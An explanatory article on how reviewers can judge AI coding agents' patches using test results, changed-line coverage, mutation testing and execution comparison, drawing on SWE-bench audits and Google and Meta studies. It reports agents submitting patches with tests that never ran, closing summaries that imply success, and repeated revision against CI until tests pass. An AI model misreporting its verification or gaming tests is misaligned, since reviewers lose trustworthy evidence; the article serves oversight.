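# Test results, coverage, execution comparison and impact analysis as evidence in the review of AI agents' code changes

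## What a text diff does not show a reviewer

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before the project adopts it. On services such as GitHub, the author proposes the change in a pull request, a page where colleagues comment on it and someone with the authority merges it into the project's code or rejects it. The main part of that page is a text diff, which lists line by line what the author added to the source files (marked with plus signs) and removed from them (minus signs), with a few unchanged lines around each edit to show where it is.

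Reviewers have not always worked from diffs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, which had fixed roles, a meeting and written checklists. Contributors to open-source projects such as the Linux kernel lived too far apart to meet, so they posted patches as text files to a mailing list, where anyone interested could read the diff and reply by email. GitHub launched in 2008 and popularized a web version of that exchange. Projects then added continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds the program and runs its tests on every proposed change, and posts the outcome on the pull request. In one study the paper cites, over 90% of the sampled GitHub projects had set up CI, and teams increasingly require a change to pass it before a human starts to read.

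A test is a short program that runs part of the larger one on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The line that makes the comparison is an assertion. `assert days_in_february(2028) == 29`, for instance, fails if the function returns 28. The broader term is test oracle: whatever decides whether an observed output is right, usually an assertion but sometimes a person looking at a screen. Oracles need a name of their own because they can be wrong. A programmer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year may write a function that returns 29 for February 2100, then a test that expects 29, and the test will pass. (February 2100 has 28 days.)

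AI coding agents are language models that read a project's files, edit them and run commands with little supervision. Like human developers, they submit their work as a patch, often with tests and a description. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that AI-written contributions go through more rounds of review than human ones, and they argue that because of AI, code now takes less effort to write and more to review. Whoever wrote the patch, the reviewer has to decide whether the patched program does what was asked and whether everything that worked before still works. Both questions are about how the program behaves when it runs, which a text diff does not show.

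### What engineers want to know about a change

*How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, by Tao, Dang and colleagues, reports a survey of Microsoft engineers from December 2011. The researchers drew 15 questions about code changes from the research literature and invited 1,279 randomly chosen staff to rate them. They got 180 responses, 99 from developers, 56 from testers and 25 from program managers. Reviewing other people's changes was the most common reason for needing to understand a change, chosen by 121 of the 180. Respondents scored each question from 0 to 3 on its importance and on how hard it was to answer with the tools they had.

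Five questions averaged above 2 for importance. They concerned the reason for the change, its completeness, its correctness, its effect on the design, and whether it breaks code elsewhere. The reason for the change was rated the most important and the easiest to find out, with a difficulty score of about 1. In follow-up interviews, 17 engineers explained that a decent description from the author usually covers it. Only "does this change break any code elsewhere?" scored above 2 for both importance and difficulty. The hardest question to answer was whether other places in the code needed a similar edit. How the change alters the program's runtime behavior and whether the author missed a place also ranked near the top for difficulty.

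Tao and colleagues then asked 23 of the respondents by email how they currently find out whether a change breaks anything. Mostly they ran tests, which took time and were only as good as the test suite. Otherwise they found the code that uses the changed part and read it, or stepped through it in a debugger when reading was not enough. One had tried all the usual tools and still felt less confident in changes than they wanted to. Another complained that diff tools were "missing a level of understanding object relationships", and wanted to select a changed function in the diff and get a list of everything that calls it. A third wanted a tool that uses coverage data to flag existing tests related to a change.

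This survey of opinion at one company is fifteen years old and had a response rate of about 16%. Its ratings show what engineers felt they lacked, but not whether they would judge patches better if they had it. The complaint has lasted, though. In 2026, Kamalı and colleagues named missing rationale and behavioral context as reviewers' primary challenge. The survey also found that the reason for a change was easy to learn, because a colleague had written it down and a reviewer could ask that colleague about it. This may be less true of agent patches, since the agent generates the description as well as the code.

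### Four kinds of evidence beside the diff

Tools can supply some of this missing information. Test results, the most familiar kind, list which tests passed and which failed on the new version. They show whether the program gives the expected output on the inputs that somebody chose to test. A coverage report shows which new or modified lines those tests ran, and so whether a passing run exercised the change at all.

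Test results and coverage are little help with behavior that nobody thought to test. Execution comparison can help there by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and listing the inputs where the outputs or errors differ. This helps reviewers see what the program now does differently, which is close to the question about behavior that the Microsoft engineers found hard. Nobody has to specify the correct output in advance, but the reviewer still has to decide whether each difference is welcome. Static change impact analysis uses the source code, without running it, to identify other parts of the program that the change may affect. This at least narrows the search for code that the change might break elsewhere.

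A diff, a coverage report and a test suite can all miss an omission. A diff lists only changed lines, so a forgotten branch does not appear in it. A coverage tool cannot count lines that do not exist, and a test exposes missing behavior only if its author thought of that behavior. Omissions are common in agents' work. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to resolve real issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' own tests, and in 76 of those failures the patch left out something the task required.

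### A patch that reads correctly

One of the 76 is a good running example because its code is short and its mistake is easy to miss. It concerns Django, a Python web framework that lets developers query databases through Python calls. `Article.objects.filter(author__isnull=True)` fetches the articles without an author, and the same call with `False` fetches those with one.

Django's developers intended the `isnull` lookup to take only `True` or `False`, but it accepted almost any value. In *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, a ticket on Django's public bug tracker, Ericson reported that other values worked in simple queries but silently returned wrong results in some queries that join two tables. When given a non-boolean value that counts as true in Python, Django kept an inner join where it needed an outer one. An inner join discards rows that have no match in the other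 table, which are the rows an `isnull=True` query is looking for. After some discussion, the agreed request was for Django to raise an error for any non-boolean value.

GPT-5.4 received this task and produced the following edit, with the text of the error message cut here:

```diff
+        if self.rhs not in (True, False):
+            raise ValueError(...)
         sql, params = compiler.compile(self.lhs)
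```

`self.rhs` is the value on the right-hand side of the lookup, such as the `True` in `author__isnull=True`. Read as English, the condition matches the ticket's request almost word for word: if the value is neither `True` nor `False`, raise an error. The edit is in the right function, before the code that builds the query. The agent also added a regression test, which guards against a fault coming back. The test runs a query with `isnull=1` and asserts that Django raises a `ValueError` with the new message.

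The integer 1 gets past this guard. Python's boolean type is a subtype of its integer type, and `True == 1` holds, as van Rossum (2002) specified in *PEP 285* when he proposed the type. For a tuple such as `(True, False)`, `x in y` is true if any element of `y` is the same object as `x` or equals `x`, a rule that Hettinger (2021) sets out for Python's sequence types in *Misleading membersip expression documentation*. The integer 1 is a different object from `True` but equals it, so `1 not in (True, False)` is false, and Python skips the line that raises the error. Django then builds the query just as it did before the patch. Zero also gets through, because it equals `False`. A string such as `'true'` equals neither element and does trigger the error.

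Mariusz Felisiak, the Django maintainer who handled the ticket, had sketched a working guard there: `if not isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`. It checks the value's type, so it rejects 1. He also said he could imagine many people using 1 and 0 in place of booleans. If he was right, the agent's guard misses the common mistake and catches only unusual ones.

A reviewer can find this defect by reading, since the diff contains both halves of the contradiction, the tuple in the guard and the 1 in the test. Guo and colleagues' description of it as invisible without execution is therefore a little strong. But the reviewer has to remember that `1 == True` in Python and be suspicious enough to connect the two, and nothing in the diff prompts either. When Guo and colleagues gave the issue and the diff to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and sampled its verdict five times, it accepted the patch every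 time. One weak reviewer on one patch is thin evidence about people, but most programmers will be familiar with approving a condition too quickly because it reads like the specification.

### Who ran the check, and who chose the expected answer

The agent's own test would have caught the mistake, because it supplies 1 as input and expects an error, which the guard does not raise. The agent tried several times to run the test, but setup problems prevented it from ever running. The sandbox refused one command because it contained an absolute path, and the test runner collected zero tests. The agent then ended the session with a call that describes a minimal fix to make `isnull` reject non-boolean values. A reviewer of the resulting pull request would see a sensible regression test in the diff and could easily assume that someone had seen it pass.

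That assumption is the reason to keep two sorts of evidence apart. Agent-reported evidence is test output, logs or summaries that come from the agent that wrote the patch and that nobody else has rerun. The closing message in the Django case belongs here, and so would a pasted line reading "all tests pass". An independent check runs outside the agent's control, and its expected result does not derive from the agent's own code. Guo and colleagues draw a similar line between "testimony", which is the agent's own text including any test output in its log, and "grounded" evidence, which rests on a check that the review system ran for itself. (Between them they put "structured" evidence, material that software has sorted and labeled for the reviewer without checking it.)

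Independence, as defined above, requires more than rerunning the agent's test. If the project's CI had run the test, the result would no longer have been agent-reported, and in this instance that would have been enough, because the test would have visibly failed. But suppose the agent had chosen the string `'true'` as its example of a bad value. The guard rejects that string, so the test would pass on CI every time, and 1 would still get through. The agent would not control the run, but it would still have chosen the input and the expected answer, so the test could miss whatever the agent had overlooked.

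Guo and colleagues checked the patch independently with the Django project's own tests, which the agent never had access to. These included a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old version and passes on a version with an accepted fix. The agent's patch failed this test, so they labeled it defective. When they showed Llama-3.1-8B that result, it rejected the patch all five times.

Even this result needs careful interpretation, because the project's test checks for behavior that differs from the ticket's description. Debian's copy of the Django 3.2 source includes a test of the same name, which passes the integer 1 to `isnull` in four different queries and expects a deprecation warning. The description at the top of the ticket specified an error, but Felisiak decided further down that Django should first warn people who use non-boolean values and only start raising errors in version 4.0.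 A patch with his `isinstance` guard and a `ValueError` would match the description and handle 1 correctly, but it would fail this test too. The verdict on the agent's patch is right, since 1 does get through, but the failure alone does not show that the `1 == True` slip caused it.

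## Test results: what a passing run establishes

Reviewers usually see test results as a green check mark or a red cross beside the name of a CI job. The check mark means that the job's commands finished without reporting an error. How much a reviewer can learn from this about the patch depends on which commands ran, which tests they included and who started them.

### From patch to green check

A configuration file in the project's repository lists the commands that the CI service runs. When someone proposes a change, the service starts a clean machine, copies the new version onto it, installs the required libraries and builds the program. In a compiled language such as Java or Rust, the build alone stops some bad patches, because code that calls a nonexistent function will not compile. Python code gets no such check by default, so a misspelled name on a rarely used line causes an error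 only when that line runs.

CI then runs tests, though often not all of them. A large company's full suite would take too long to run for every small change, so its CI picks the tests that seem related. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, and its grader also runs only some tests, those in the files that the developers edited when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 patches by three agents that had passed the grader on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human engineers. When they ran every test file in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One changed how Django encodes session data under an older hashing setting. It passed the selected files but failed a test elsewhere of the function that decodes the data,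 apparently because the new encoding and the existing decoder did not match.

A test runner, the program that finds and runs the tests, prints each outcome and ends with a numeric exit status. By convention zero means success, and CI shows it as green. The status can be zero even if the run tested very little, because developers mark some tests to be skipped on some systems and some runners treat a run that finds no tests as a success. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, gives examples of worse errors. The UTBoost project corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and this alone changed the verdict on 79 patches in the Verified subset. In an older benchmark of bugs in the PHP language, the patched copy of PHP helped to judge its own tests. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the list of tests that the runner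 found, the outcome of each and the full log. A reviewer could quickly compare the number of tests that ran with the number in a recent run of the old version, which would catch the crudest of these problems.

Some tests are flaky: they pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, perhaps because they depend on timing or a network. A common remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept a later pass. This clears false alarms but also hides real faults that appear only some of the time. If a patch introduces a bug that makes a test fail on half of its runs, and CI accepts any pass in three tries, the check passes seven times in eight. Researchers can be stricter. To remove flaky tests, Wang and colleagues took each test that had counted against an agent's patch and ran it 20 times on the developers' own fix. A test that fails at random on one run in ten would still pass all 20 about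 12% of the time, so even this method misses some flaky tests.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

The project test that exposed the Django patch was a fail-to-pass test. A pass-to-pass test passes on both the old version and the fixed one. Benchmarks run both kinds because each kind rules out different mistakes.

When a fail-to-pass test passes on a new patch, the patch has at least changed the behavior that the test examines. The earlier failure is part of the evidence because it shows that the test can detect the problem. CI normally runs only the new version, so when a pull request contains both a fix and its regression test, a green check shows that the test passes now but not that it failed before. A reviewer can check for the earlier failure by undoing the source edits and running the new test.

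Even then, the test covers only the examples in it. In the Django case, a test of the string `'true'` would have been a genuine fail-to-pass test, but the agent's faulty guard would have passed it. A fail-to-pass test can also reject patches that solve the problem differently, if it requires a particular error message or function name that the issue never mentioned.

Pass-to-pass tests rule out damage to the behavior they check. They give no evidence that the patch did what the issue asked for, since an empty patch passes them all. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed a repair system the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests while it worked. Some of the resulting patches passed those tests but failed the regression tests that the researchers had held back. A pass-to-pass test can also fail because the request contradicts what the test expects. Someone then has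 to change the test's expectation, and that edit deserves as much of the reviewer's attention as the source code.

### How the results reach the reviewer

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta, built on Llama language models, that repairs tests already failing in merged code. A separate rule-based program finds the failure, tries to trace it to the change that caused it and opens a task. The agent then reads files, edits them and reruns the tests until it has a candidate patch. Before a person sees the patch, Meta's system checks that the broken test now passes, has a second language model judge whether an engineer would find the patch acceptable, and submits it to CI. The reviewer receives the diff with the passing test results, the CI signals, and a link to the log of the agent's steps and the original task.

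This is a good arrangement because the company's own systems supply the results, but reviewers still did not accept most of the patches. From February to April 2025 the agent published 1,589 patches, all of which had passed the three checks. Engineers merged 405 of the 1,285 they reviewed (31.5%).

The merge rate understates how many patches were correct. Maddila and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 comments by engineers and found that 47 were about tests that somebody had already fixed or that were flaky. Flaky tests can also produce false fail-to-pass results. If a test fails by chance before the patch and passes by chance after it, a patch that does nothing appears to work. Meta responded by rerunning each test to confirm that it failed reliably before the agent started, and by moving the agent to a more consistent environment.

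Other comments concerned patches that passed the test but were wrong for the product, such as one that would have removed a setting still in use. The second language model was meant to catch unsuitable patches, but on 244 patches that engineers had labeled, it missed 115 of the 187 unacceptable ones and wrongly discarded 11 of the 57 acceptable ones.

A reviewer of a commercial agent's changes may see test results from both the agent's own runs and the project's CI. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, its Copilot agent can run tests and linters (programs that look for common mistakes and bad style) in a temporary environment before it submits its work. The session log shows these runs, and every commit message links to the log. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the project's CI workflows do not start by default when Copilot pushes changes, because a workflow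 may have access to passwords and other secrets. Unless the project has turned this safeguard off, someone has to inspect the changes and click "Approve and run workflows", and until then the reviewer has only agent-reported test results.

Agents built by Cursor, an AI code editor company, test a program by using it on a virtual desktop. They then attach screenshots, videos and log references so that people can check a change "without checking out the branch locally" (Cursor, *Capabilities*). A video is good evidence that the feature worked once, on the path the agent chose to film. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced an agent that supports its account of a task with citations to terminal logs and test output. Under the instructions OpenAI published with it, the agent puts these citations in its final answer to the user, not in the pull request text, so a colleague who reviews the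 change on GitHub may never see them. OpenAI still called it essential that users review and validate all the agent's code by hand.

Agents also react to the project's CI. Cursor's agents automatically try to repair CI failures on their own pull requests, with up to ten follow-ups. Anthropic suggests that people tell its Claude model to tag them only if something fails, in which case green runs "land quietly in the thread". Both features save time, and both change what a green check means. Wu and colleagues point out that once test results have guided the revision of a patch, those tests have helped to select it and can no longer count as unseen validation. A patch that turned green on the eighth attempt may be right, but it has had eight chances to satisfy the tests without satisfying the request. (When the agent wrote the tests too, there is a further problem, which a later section takes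 up.)

### What a pass is worth

A little probability makes the effect of all this easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that a patch is correct before anyone runs the tests, *a* the chance that a correct patch passes, and *b* the chance that a wrong one passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a passing patch is correct:

P(correct | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

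Suppose that *p* = 0.6, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3. Of 100 such patches, 60 are correct and all 60 pass. Of the 40 wrong ones, 12 pass. A reviewer looking at the 72 green pull requests is looking at 60 good patches and 12 bad ones, so the chance that a given one is correct is 60/72, or 0.83. The tests have removed 28 of the 40 bad patches, yet one green patch in six is still wrong. The numbers are invented, and changing them one at a time shows which matter:

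| Situation | *p* | *a* | *b* | P(correct given pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Tests that catch more faults | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Harder task or weaker agent | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| Easier task or stronger agent | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| Tests that also reject valid patches | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 |

Skipped tests, generous retries and repeated attempts against the same tests tend to raise *b*. Tests that insist on one particular implementation lower *a*, which makes a pass slightly less informative and a failure much less informative. In the last row, 46 of 100 patches fail, and 18 of those 46 (about 39%) are correct.

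Reviewers don't know *p* for a given patch, so the formula is mainly useful for working out what further evidence would help. The ratio *a*/*b* measures the strength of the tests. In the starting case, the odds that the patch is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by 1/0.3 to give 5 to 1. A second check of equal strength would raise them to nearly 17 to 1, but only if it misses different faults from the first. Running the same suite again in another place adds almost no evidence.

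### Patches that pass and are wrong

The quantity *b* is the hardest to measure, because a project's own tests cannot be used to find the errors they miss. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues compared each of their 877 passing patches with the fix that the developers had merged. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with one of the two patches and fail with the other, which is a special case of comparing two versions of a program as they run.

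PatchDiff first sets aside agent patches that are identical to the developers' fix except for comments. It then runs the project's existing tests and records the chain of function calls from each test to a function that either patch modified. The first function in each chain that is outside the test files becomes a target. Developers already test this function directly, so they presumably have expectations about what it should do. PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets, preferring those closest to the modified code.

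For each target, PatchDiff gives GPT-4o-mini, a small model by 2025 standards, both patches, the surrounding code and example call chains, and prompts it to reason about how the patches differ and then write a test file that distinguishes them. The model produces ten files per target. If a file does not distinguish the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets the test results and up to two rounds to repair those tests. PatchDiff then discards tests that exercise anything other than the targets and runs the rest 20 times with each patch. It keeps those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

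These tests separated 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) from the developers' fixes. Running all the developers' tests had not caught 215 of the 260. The researchers examined a sample of 77 by hand to learn why the patches behaved differently. In 36, the agent and the developers made the same change but implemented it in ways that diverged on some input. In 21, the agent altered something that the developers left alone. Another 16 had nothing in common with the developers' approach, and only 4 lacked a change that the developers had made. By contrast, omissions accounted for 76 of the 101 failures that Guo and colleagues studied. The two teams defined their categories differently, but the contrast makes sense because fail-to-pass tests are best at catching missing behavior. The wrong patches that remain after testing are more likely to do something extra or slightly different.

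A patch can differ from the developers' patch and still be correct. Of the 77, Wang and colleagues judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 had passed every developer test. Eleven of the 22 solved the issue but broke something else, and six solved it only for some inputs. Three made unnecessary changes that did harm. The other two contained plain coding errors, such as a handler, on a line that no test ran, for a type of exception that the program had never defined.

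One of the eleven that broke something else comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when asked to create an ordinary point on a plane. This happened because the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number was returning a value that Python counts as true, whatever the number. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which fixed the example in the issue and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff produced a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version raises an error for it, but the agent's version accepts it. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to see this without reading SymPy's code beyond the two patches.

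In one undecided case, saving a figure as a Python object in Matplotlib, a plotting library, caused an error. The agent's patch saves the figure without its canvas, the object that draws it, and leaves the canvas empty on loading. With the developers' fix, the canvas is available after loading. The issue does not specify what should happen to the canvas, so a test that shows the difference cannot establish which behavior is correct, and the maintainers have to decide.

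Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, and that this inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. That estimate treats all the undecided patches as correct. Treating them all as wrong would raise the share to about 31%, so the chance that a passing patch was correct was between 0.69 and 0.89. The three agents made 1,500 attempts between them, and if all 623 that failed the grader were wrong, *b*, the share of wrong patches that passed, was between 0.14 and 0.30. Both ranges are probably optimistic, because they count a patch as correct whenever GPT-4o-mini found no input that exposed a difference.

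### Audits from 2026

The agents that Wang and colleagues studied are at least two generations older than current ones, and better agents raise *p*. Whether they also lower *b* is less clear. More recent audits still find that many passing patches fail closer examination, although each audit measures something slightly different.

Wu and colleagues report on SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed the old ones (about 20%). Some of the rejected patches may have been valid. In 53 of the 500 tasks, an early version of the new tests depended on details of the developers' own solutions, and the project revised or removed those tests before counting the rejections.

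OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, after the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Software engineers and AI agents reviewed the suspicious tasks, and OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some tests required implementation details missing from the task description, which lowers *a*. Others barely checked the requested feature, which raises *b*. The engineers judged these thin tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the AI reviewers' figure. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

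*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the agents against that rate instead of 100% to reach the figure of about half.

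Their reasons ranged from poor code quality, which functional tests don't measure, to breaking other code and failing to fix the issue. METR's result is therefore not an estimate of how many passing patches are incorrect, and its share is unsurprisingly larger than the share Wang and colleagues found. The maintainers worked without CI and saw only the agents' first attempts, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the objections.

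METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the grader. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues these patches addressed, so failing results on this benchmark were usually right, unlike on SWE-Bench Pro.

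## Coverage of the changed lines, and whether the tests check anything

A test suite can pass without running a single line of the patch. Coverage tools show when this happens by adding recording instructions to the program (called instrumentation), running the tests, and listing the lines that ran.

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that the tests take, so an `if` counts twice, once for true and once for false. Changed-line coverage applies line coverage to the patch alone:

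changed-line coverage = (added or modified executable lines that the tests run) / (all added or modified executable lines)

Google's name for it is delta coverage, and other tools use diff coverage or patch coverage. Take this small patch to a Python function:

```diff
 def shipping_cost(weight, country):
-    return 5 * weight
+    # Rates are in euros per kilogram.
+    if weight <= 0:
+        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
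+
+    rate = 5 if country == "NL" else 12
+    return rate * weight
```

Suppose the only test is `assert shipping_cost(2, "NL") == 10`. Four of the six lines the patch adds can run, and the other two are a comment and a blank line. The test runs three of the four and never reaches the `raise`, so changed-line coverage is 75%. The patch also contains two decisions with four possible outcomes in total. The test takes two of them, so branch coverage is 50%. Line coverage is higher here because it counts the `rate` line as run, even though the test never uses the foreign rate. The test would therefore still pass if the author had typed 120 instead of 12 for that rate.

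Changed-line coverage leaves out deleted lines, since they do not exist in the new version. If a patch only removes a safety check, its changed-line coverage is therefore undefined (zero divided by zero), and the reviewer needs other evidence to judge it.

Coverage of a whole file can stay high even when no test runs the patch. If tests run 190 of a file's 200 executable lines and a patch adds ten lines that no test runs, the file's coverage only drops from 95% to about 90%, while changed-line coverage is zero. When a patch touches several files, changed-line coverage is usually the total number of covered changed lines divided by the total number of executable changed lines. If one file has a single changed line, which is covered, and another has nine, all uncovered, the result is 10%, whereas averaging the two files' percentages would give 50%.

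### Coverage in Google's review tool

Google has shown coverage to its reviewers for more than a decade. *Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that handled a billion lines of code in seven programming languages. When an author sends a change for review, the system waits up to ten minutes for the test results and computes no coverage if any test fails. Otherwise it runs the tests of every affected project with instrumentation and merges the results, so a line counts as covered if any of these tests runs it. If the author edits the change during the review, the system computes coverage again after the final version goes into the codebase. Until then, anyone can request up-to-date figures with a button.

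The review tool colors the line numbers beside the diff green for lines that the tests ran, orange for lines they did not run, and white for lines that cannot run. An earlier design used red instead of orange, but developers confused the coverage colors with the green and red that the diff already used for added and deleted lines. The tool also gives each file's coverage as a percentage, both for the whole file and for the changed lines.

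Sometimes the changed lines have no coverage colors. Programs instrumented to measure coverage run more slowly and use more memory, so tests that normally pass may time out or become flaky. Missing coverage data may therefore mean only that the coverage run failed.

In February 2019, Ivanković and colleagues asked 3,000 randomly chosen contributors to Google's code how often they found coverage useful, and 512 replied. When reviewing code, 40% found it useful "often" or "very often" and another 28% "sometimes". When writing code, the figures were 45% and 25%. One respondent considered coverage more important for reviewing than for writing, because without it they could not quickly see whether the tests reached the edge cases. These results are the impressions of only the roughly one in six people who replied. The team did not determine whether showing coverage speeds up reviews or leads authors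 to add tests.

*Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that Google ran from March to June 2019. The system computed coverage as usual but hid it on 29,149 randomly chosen changes and displayed it on 28,557 others. Showing coverage made no detectable difference to the tests, and the median change in coverage during review was zero in both groups. However, reviewers who could see coverage spent 11% less time actively reviewing, a median of 584 seconds compared with 658 seconds for those who could not.

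That difference is probably a little too large because it leaves out reviews in which somebody tried to open the detailed coverage log. Those were 5.7% of the group that saw coverage and 3.4% of the group that did not, and they took about three times as long, so the exclusion removed more slow reviews from the group that saw coverage. The experiment did not measure whether reviewers caught more faults. The median change already had over 90% coverage when it arrived, which left the change's author little room to improve, so the result may not hold for projects with weaker tests.

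The researchers suspected that colored line numbers were hard to act on, because an untested logging statement is the same orange as an untested calculation. Their tool, Productive Coverage, comments on an uncovered line only if similar code elsewhere at Google has good tests or runs often in production. While introducing it in 2022, they withheld some of its comments, which gave them a comparison. Test coverage of the code in question rose during 8% of reviews where the tool withheld its comment, 12% where it posted one that nobody reacted to, and over 50% where an author or reviewer had marked the comment as helpful, though people presumably click on comments they already intend to act on. In one review, a reviewer used such a comment to ask for a test of a failing call, and the author found a bug while writing the test.

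### Lines that run and go unchecked

A line can run during a test without any assertion depending on what it did. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, illustrate this with a Java example, which looks like this in Python:

```python
def view(self):
    buf = Buffer()
    buf.append(self.internal_buf)
    return buf

def test_view():
    b = Buffer("internal buffer")
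    assert b.view() is not None
```

`view` should return a new buffer with the same contents. The test runs all three lines of `view`, which gives 100% coverage, but it asserts only that `view` returned something. If someone deletes the `append` line, `view` returns an empty buffer and the test still passes.

Deleting that line produces a mutant, a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault. A test kills a mutant by failing on it. If every test passes, the mutant survives, which shows the reviewer a specific fault that the tests miss. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared coverage and mutation score for tests written by people and by three coding agents, and found that coverage was higher for all four. Tests by Anthropic's Claude, for example, ran 90.5% of the lines and killed 75.2% of the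 mutants, while the human tests ran 73.0% and killed 56.6%.

Google shows surviving mutants to reviewers as comments on the diff. Its service mutates only changed lines that the tests cover, because a mutant on a line that no test runs is bound to survive. It skips code that engineers rarely want to test, such as logging and time limits. On each remaining line it makes at most one mutant, by replacing an arithmetic, logical or comparison operator, inserting an operator such as a negation, or deleting a statement. It then runs the tests that cover the line and posts some of the survivors, at most seven per changed file. A reviewer who thinks a mutant exposes a real gap can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a test, and there is also a "Not useful" button.

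Without filtering, there would be too many mutants for a reviewer to go through. In a sample of 5,000 changes, generating every possible mutant gave a median of 820 per change. Limiting the service to one mutant per line reduced the median to 77, and also skipping uninteresting code reduced it to 7, before the tests had killed any.

Some mutants survive for harmless reasons. For example, removing a cache lookup makes a function slower but does not change its result, so no ordinary test can kill that mutant. When the project began, Google's developers judged only 15% of the mutants useful. Engineers turned the complaints into more than a hundred rules about which mutants to skip, and the useful share rose to 89%. These percentages count only mutants that somebody clicked on, about 67,000 of the 2.1 million that the service posted over the period the paper covers, so nobody knows what reviewers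 thought of the rest.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined whether killing mutants would prevent real bugs, using 1,502 fixes of high-priority bugs at Google. The study generated mutants of each faulty version on the lines that the fix would later change. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), the existing tests missed at least one mutant that the tests accompanying the fix killed. The existing tests already covered the faulty code, so a coverage report would not have shown a gap.

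The researchers made this estimate in hindsight. They knew which lines to examine and made every mutant their rules allowed, whereas the live service makes one per line and the programmer must then write a suitable test. They also looked at 50 of the 459 bugs that no mutant matched. For 23 of them, no obvious kind of mutation would have helped, for example because the fault was in a configuration or in the specification itself. Even when mutants reveal that the tests barely check an algorithm, they cannot reveal that the programmer chose the wrong one.

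### Does coverage predict whether tests find bugs?

Studies of human-written tests disagree on whether test suites with higher coverage find more bugs. Ivanković and colleagues cite research at Microsoft and Avaya in which higher coverage was associated with fewer errors after release, and a study at Ericsson that found very little correlation between the two. Much of the dispute is about suite size, because larger suites tend to run more code and catch more faults. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed largely disappeared when they compared suites with equal numbers of tests. Papadakis and colleagues later found much the same for the correlation between mutation scores and finding real bugs.

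*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated this work on tests written by language models. The study used 318 Java methods with documented bugs, each with the developers' later fix. Eleven models, two of them run in two modes, wrote tests for every method, once from the fixed code and once from the buggy code, producing over 100,000 tests. The tests for a method counted as detecting its bug if at least one failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code.

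When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs. The linear correlation across the 13 model settings was 0.86, and the relationship held when the number of tests was fixed at five or ten per method. But within a single model's output, the correlation between coverage and detection was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from buggy code, coverage was a poor guide to bug detection, both across models and within a single model's output.

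One of the methods, for example, compares two pieces of text and should return true if their contents match, even when Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returns false when it compares "abc" stored as an ordinary string with "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`. A model given the correct code wrote a test that asserts the two are equal, but when given the buggy code it wrote a test that asserts they are not. Both tests run the comparison and add to coverage, but the second passes only if the bug is present.

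A reviewer of an agent's pull request usually has one agent's tests for one patch, and the patch may well be faulty. Coverage of 95% rather than 80% is therefore little reason for extra confidence. Low coverage is more informative, because a test cannot expose a fault in a line that it never runs.

This evidence applies to agents only to a limited extent. The strong correlation is based on 13 data points, all the code was Java, and the models saw the method and its surroundings but no request describing the intended behavior. An agent that has read the issue may be less likely to treat a bug as correct.

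### Coverage in agents' pull requests

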